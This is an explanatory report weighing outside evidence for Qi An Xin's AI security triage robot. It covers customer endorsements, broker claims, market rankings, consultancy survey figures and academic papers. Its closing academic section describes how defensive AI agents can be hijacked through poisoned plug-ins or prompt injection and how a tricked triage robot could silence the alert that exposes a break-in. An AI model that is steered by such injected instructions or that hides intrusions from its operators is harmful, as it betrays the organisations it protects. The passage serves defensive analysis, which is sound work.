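The magazine is right that AI is most useful where the defence has to interpret language, since no fixed list can contain every way of wording an attack or disguising a secret. But clever wording can deceive a model that screens prompts, just as it can deceive the model being protected, whereas it can't deceive a database that refuses a request because the user lacks permission. An organisation would do better to restrict what its model can access first, and then use AI to filter what remains. Qi's recommendations are compatible with this, since he listed stronger permission controls alongside "AI versus AI" in the interview with Lu.

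## What have people outside the company found?

Customers, stockbrokers, market researchers and academics have all commented on AI security products like Qi An Xin's, listed here roughly from least to most independent. The customers gave their views of Qi An Xin's security robot through the company. The academics are the most independent, but they write about this type of product in general. None of them reports an independent measurement of how often the robot is wrong.

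### Customers

BOE and Geely signed up for the robot on the day it launched, so they evidently expected it to be useful. Qi An Xin reported the signings in its September 2023 magazine but gave no results, which is unsurprising for such a new product.

The Bank of Beijing's account is better evidence because the bank had worked with the robot for several months. Li Qiang, who plans systems architecture in the bank's IT department, said that the accuracy and speed of the robot's triage had both reached the level the bank hoped for. His comments appear in Qi An Xin's own magazine, in its account of the March 2024 launch. He gave no figures, so readers can't tell what that level was.

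Li Qiang was more cautious about difficult cases. He described results for routine triage, but for medium and serious incidents he spoke of the robot's broad potential to help. He also said the bank would go on to use it against AI-generated false information and to train staff.

Presumably the bank compared the robot's verdicts with those of its own analysts, and publishing that comparison would be more informative than any endorsement. A vendor also chooses which customers to quote, and one that tried the robot and gave up is unlikely to appear in the company magazine. Other customers' praise concerns only the principle. The Sinopec manager who spoke of beating magic with magic was talking about AI defence in general, and the editor who quoted him in the June 2024 issue admitted that "AI-driven security" is far from easy to put into practice.

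### Brokers

Stockbrokers write for investors and mostly pass on what companies tell them. Xiong and Ku (2023), writing for Guosen Securities in *信息安全深度剖析6* (roughly, "Information security in depth, part 6"), cited Qi An Xin for the claim that one robot equals more than 60 experts and brings in about 20 million yuan. They called AI's savings in time and staff "obvious" without citing a trial. They also recommended the whole sector to investors, and Guosen discloses that it may own shares in the companies it covers or seek business from them.

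Their report is still useful because it sets out what Qi An Xin's rivals were claiming at the same time. All the figures below come from the companies themselves.

| Company | Product | Claim in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Qi An Xin | Q-GPT | One robot equals more than 60 experts |
| Sangfor | Security GPT 2.0 | Takes on over 80% of alert analysis and similar work; closes an incident in 96.6% less time |
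| DBAPPSecurity | Hengnao | Reduces 8,000 to 9,000 alerts to about 18 |
| NSFOCUS | NSFGPT | Cuts analysis and response from six hours to minutes |
| Palo Alto Networks | XSIAM | Customers resolve incidents in between 16 minutes and five hours |

A buyer could not use the table to choose between these products. Sangfor's 96.6 per cent cut means an incident takes about a twenty-ninth of the time it used to. Qi An Xin later claimed a 98 per cent cut for a single threat, to a fiftieth of the time, but the two companies may have used different baselines and stopped timing at different points. DBAPPSecurity's reduction from 8,000 alerts to 18 is the most striking figure and the hardest to interpret. It is an achievement only if the discarded alerts were harmless or duplicates, and a program that discarded alerts at random could also leave 18.

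Xiong and Ku describe Large Model Guard as conventional security technology installed on staff computers and on the network.

The other broker, Huaan Securities, estimated that a robot could replace 70 experts. Its note deserves some caution even on ordinary accounting. In the title, Huaan says that gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of what the company sells) had recovered from a loss a year earlier. According to the note, revenue for the first half of 2023 was 2.48 billion yuan, up 26 per cent, and direct costs were 970 million, up 12 per cent. These figures imply revenue of about 1.97 billion and direct costs of about 870 million in the first half of 2022, which is a gross profit of about 1.1 billion rather than a loss.

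Huaan's analysts also expected Qi An Xin to make a net profit of 730 million yuan in 2025, on revenue of 12.2 billion. By 数据猿's tally it lost 1.287 billion, so the profit forecast was about 2 billion too high. Forecasting two years ahead is difficult, but the analysts were this wrong about the company's finances, which are their speciality, so they are weak support for a claim about how well its software detects attacks.

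### Market share and sales

The rankings Qi An Xin often cites come from established research firms. The international market research company IDC put its share of the Chinese market for network threat detection at 22.7 per cent in 2022, the largest of any vendor. The Chinese consultancy CCID ranked it first in threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods), with 13.6 per cent of a market worth 1.84 billion yuan. In its 2023 report, the CCIA, an industry association, put Qi An Xin's share of the whole Chinese security market at 9.83 per cent.

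These rankings measure how much customers spent. They cover the market before the robot went on sale, so they do not show whether people bought it.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, tested what a Qi An Xin product could do. In September 2023 the company announced that its cloud security management system was among the first to pass the institute's test for security operations centres. It credited the system's ability to find a customer's cloud equipment, detect weaknesses and spot advanced attacks in network traffic. This is closer to the evidence a buyer needs, but it concerns a different product, and the announcement gives no scores or test conditions. The CyberSec-Eval leaderboard does rank models by performance, but it does not test the robot at work on a customer's network.

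The company's accounts are even weaker evidence of how well its AI products work. In the first half of 2023 it lost 880 million yuan, less than in the same period a year earlier. It spent 47.5 per cent of its revenue on selling and 39 per cent on research and development. The half-year ended eight weeks before the robot's launch, so none of the revenue came from general sales of the robot. The much larger loss in 2025, the first full year after the upgraded robot went on general sale, suggests that AI products had not yet turned the company's finances around. The loss isn't evidence that the products work badly, because even a good product can lose money if customers have less to spend.

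Strong sales would not prove much either. A customer that suffers no break-in for a year cannot easily tell whether the product stopped the attackers or no serious attacker tried. Many organisations also buy security equipment to satisfy regulators, as Qi himself complains. The robot needs other Qi An Xin products to supply its alerts, so its most likely buyers are existing customers, who may choose it because it fits what they already own.

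Insurers could provide better evidence, because they lose money when protection fails. When the company launched its Tianhe anti-ransomware appliance in March 2024, several large insurers agreed to back it with cover. The company announced the upgraded robot on the same day but mentioned no such cover for it. Insurance cover is still imperfect evidence, since insurers can protect themselves with exclusions and high premiums.

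### How much work do comparable tools save?

The most useful outside figures come from the Chinese consultancy Shushuo Anquan (2026), in *AI重塑网络安全* (roughly, "AI is reshaping network security"). It found that leading customers of AI security products have cut working hours by 50 to 83 per cent. Their teams could therefore do between two and nearly six times as much work in the same hours, which is a large gain but well short of sixty times.

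The two figures can both be right because they measure different things. The company's figure is a count of verdicts. According to its March 2024 magazine, the upgraded robot triages 30 per cent faster than the first version and can handle more than 30,000 alerts, presumably in a day. That is 60 times the 500 that each analyst handled at the overloaded firm in Qi's keynote. The advertised multiple hardly changed despite the faster triage.

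A security team also does work that the robot does not speed up nearly as much, such as repairing servers and checking doubtful verdicts. Suppose the robot makes a share *s* of the team's work 60 times as fast and leaves the rest alone. The hours needed then fall to this fraction of the original:

(1 − *s*) + *s*/60

The hours fall by half if the robot speeds up 51 per cent of the work, and by 83 per cent, the top of the consultancy's range, if it speeds up 84 per cent. The whole team would become 60 times as productive only if the robot sped up all the work, including the repairs. Qi's estimate of an 80 per cent saving in screen-watching time is within the consultancy's range.

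The consultancy's figures come from leading customers, who probably have better data and more skilled staff than most. They cover the market in general, so they cannot show how Qi An Xin's robot compares with its rivals. They also measure hours rather than accuracy. A team can save a lot of time by trusting a tool that wrongly dismisses attacks, and may not discover the errors for months.

Several of the consultancy's other findings bear on the robot:

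- About 60 per cent of the companies surveyed named the availability and quality of data as an obstacle, more than named any other. This supports Qi's warning that a model needs good data.
- Nearly 60 per cent mentioned hallucination, in which a model states something false as if it were true.
- About a third complained that proper evaluation was missing.
- Results from privately installed systems and cloud systems differ by "an order of magnitude", presumably in the cloud's favour. A demonstration of the robot on the company's own computers might therefore look better than the product a customer ends up with.

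The consultancy also warns buyers that a product may not match its advertising, citing a Chinese joke about online shopping that contrasts the "seller's photo" with the "buyer's photo". It recommends a staged trial of 90 to 180 days that begins with reducing the number of alerts. Even 90 days is just long enough for one analyst to check the 30,000 or so alerts needed to establish a low miss rate, which would take about 60 working days at 500 alerts a day. Two or three analysts working more slowly would do it better, since someone who spends a minute on each alert will also make mistakes.

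Researchers could help by building shared tests, but Shushuo Anquan estimates that only about 7 per cent of academic work on AI for security deals with building benchmarks, compared with about a quarter for automating security operations.

### Academic researchers

Among academics, Chen Kai, Li Ding, Meng Guozhu and colleagues (2026) have the most to say about Qi's argument. Their policy paper, *人工智能赋能网络空间安全* ("Artificial intelligence for cybersecurity"), appeared in the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They work at Peking University, Zhejiang University and two of the Academy's institutes, and none lists a company as an employer. An Academy advisory project on AI funded them. They tested no products, so the paper contains their judgements but no measurements.

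Much of that judgement favours Qi. They argue that AI agents have turned network security from a contest between people and machines into one between machines, and that fixed rules and hand-installed updates cannot keep up. They want China to replace manpower with computing power. They think the United States is ahead, and point to American companies such as CrowdStrike that have automated everything from detecting an attack to responding to it. For AI's ability to attack, they cite strong evidence: Claude Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and wrote the code to exploit it. Their case that automated defence works as well is based largely on the American companies' rise and stock market value, which is again evidence about sales.

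*Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Intelligence* (Alqahtani and Kumar, 2026), a systematic review of research on language models in security, also concludes that innovation in attack is outpacing both the maturity of defences and the rules for governing them. Qi could use this finding to argue that defenders need to catch up, but a buyer could equally read it as a warning that the defensive products are not ready.

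Chen Kai and colleagues are most critical of the defensive agents. To be useful, such an agent needs wide permissions, and it relies on plug-ins and on instructions from a language model. An attacker can take control of it through a poisoned plug-in or prompt injection. The hijacked agent's actions look normal because it has permission to take them, and network traffic monitoring doesn't capture its reasoning. The attacker could then use that one agent to cross the barriers between parts of the network.

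They do not mention Qi An Xin, but this could happen with its robot even if the software took no action itself. The robot draws up repair tasks for staff, which include blocking an address, installing an update and adding an alert to an ignore list. The company says that staff need only work through the list of tasks each day. If an attacker tricked the robot into classifying an intrusion as routine, those tasks might include silencing the alert that would have exposed the break-in.

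Chen Kai and colleagues propose mostly familiar remedies: checking plug-ins before use, giving each agent as few permissions as possible, isolating it from other systems and recording what it does. They add that a model's assessment of its own work is unreliable, so someone independent should evaluate it. They suggest testing defensive agents in AI security competitions and Chinese attack-and-defence exercises. Such an exercise would be a good test of the robot, because the organisers know which attacks they launched and can count how many it missed.
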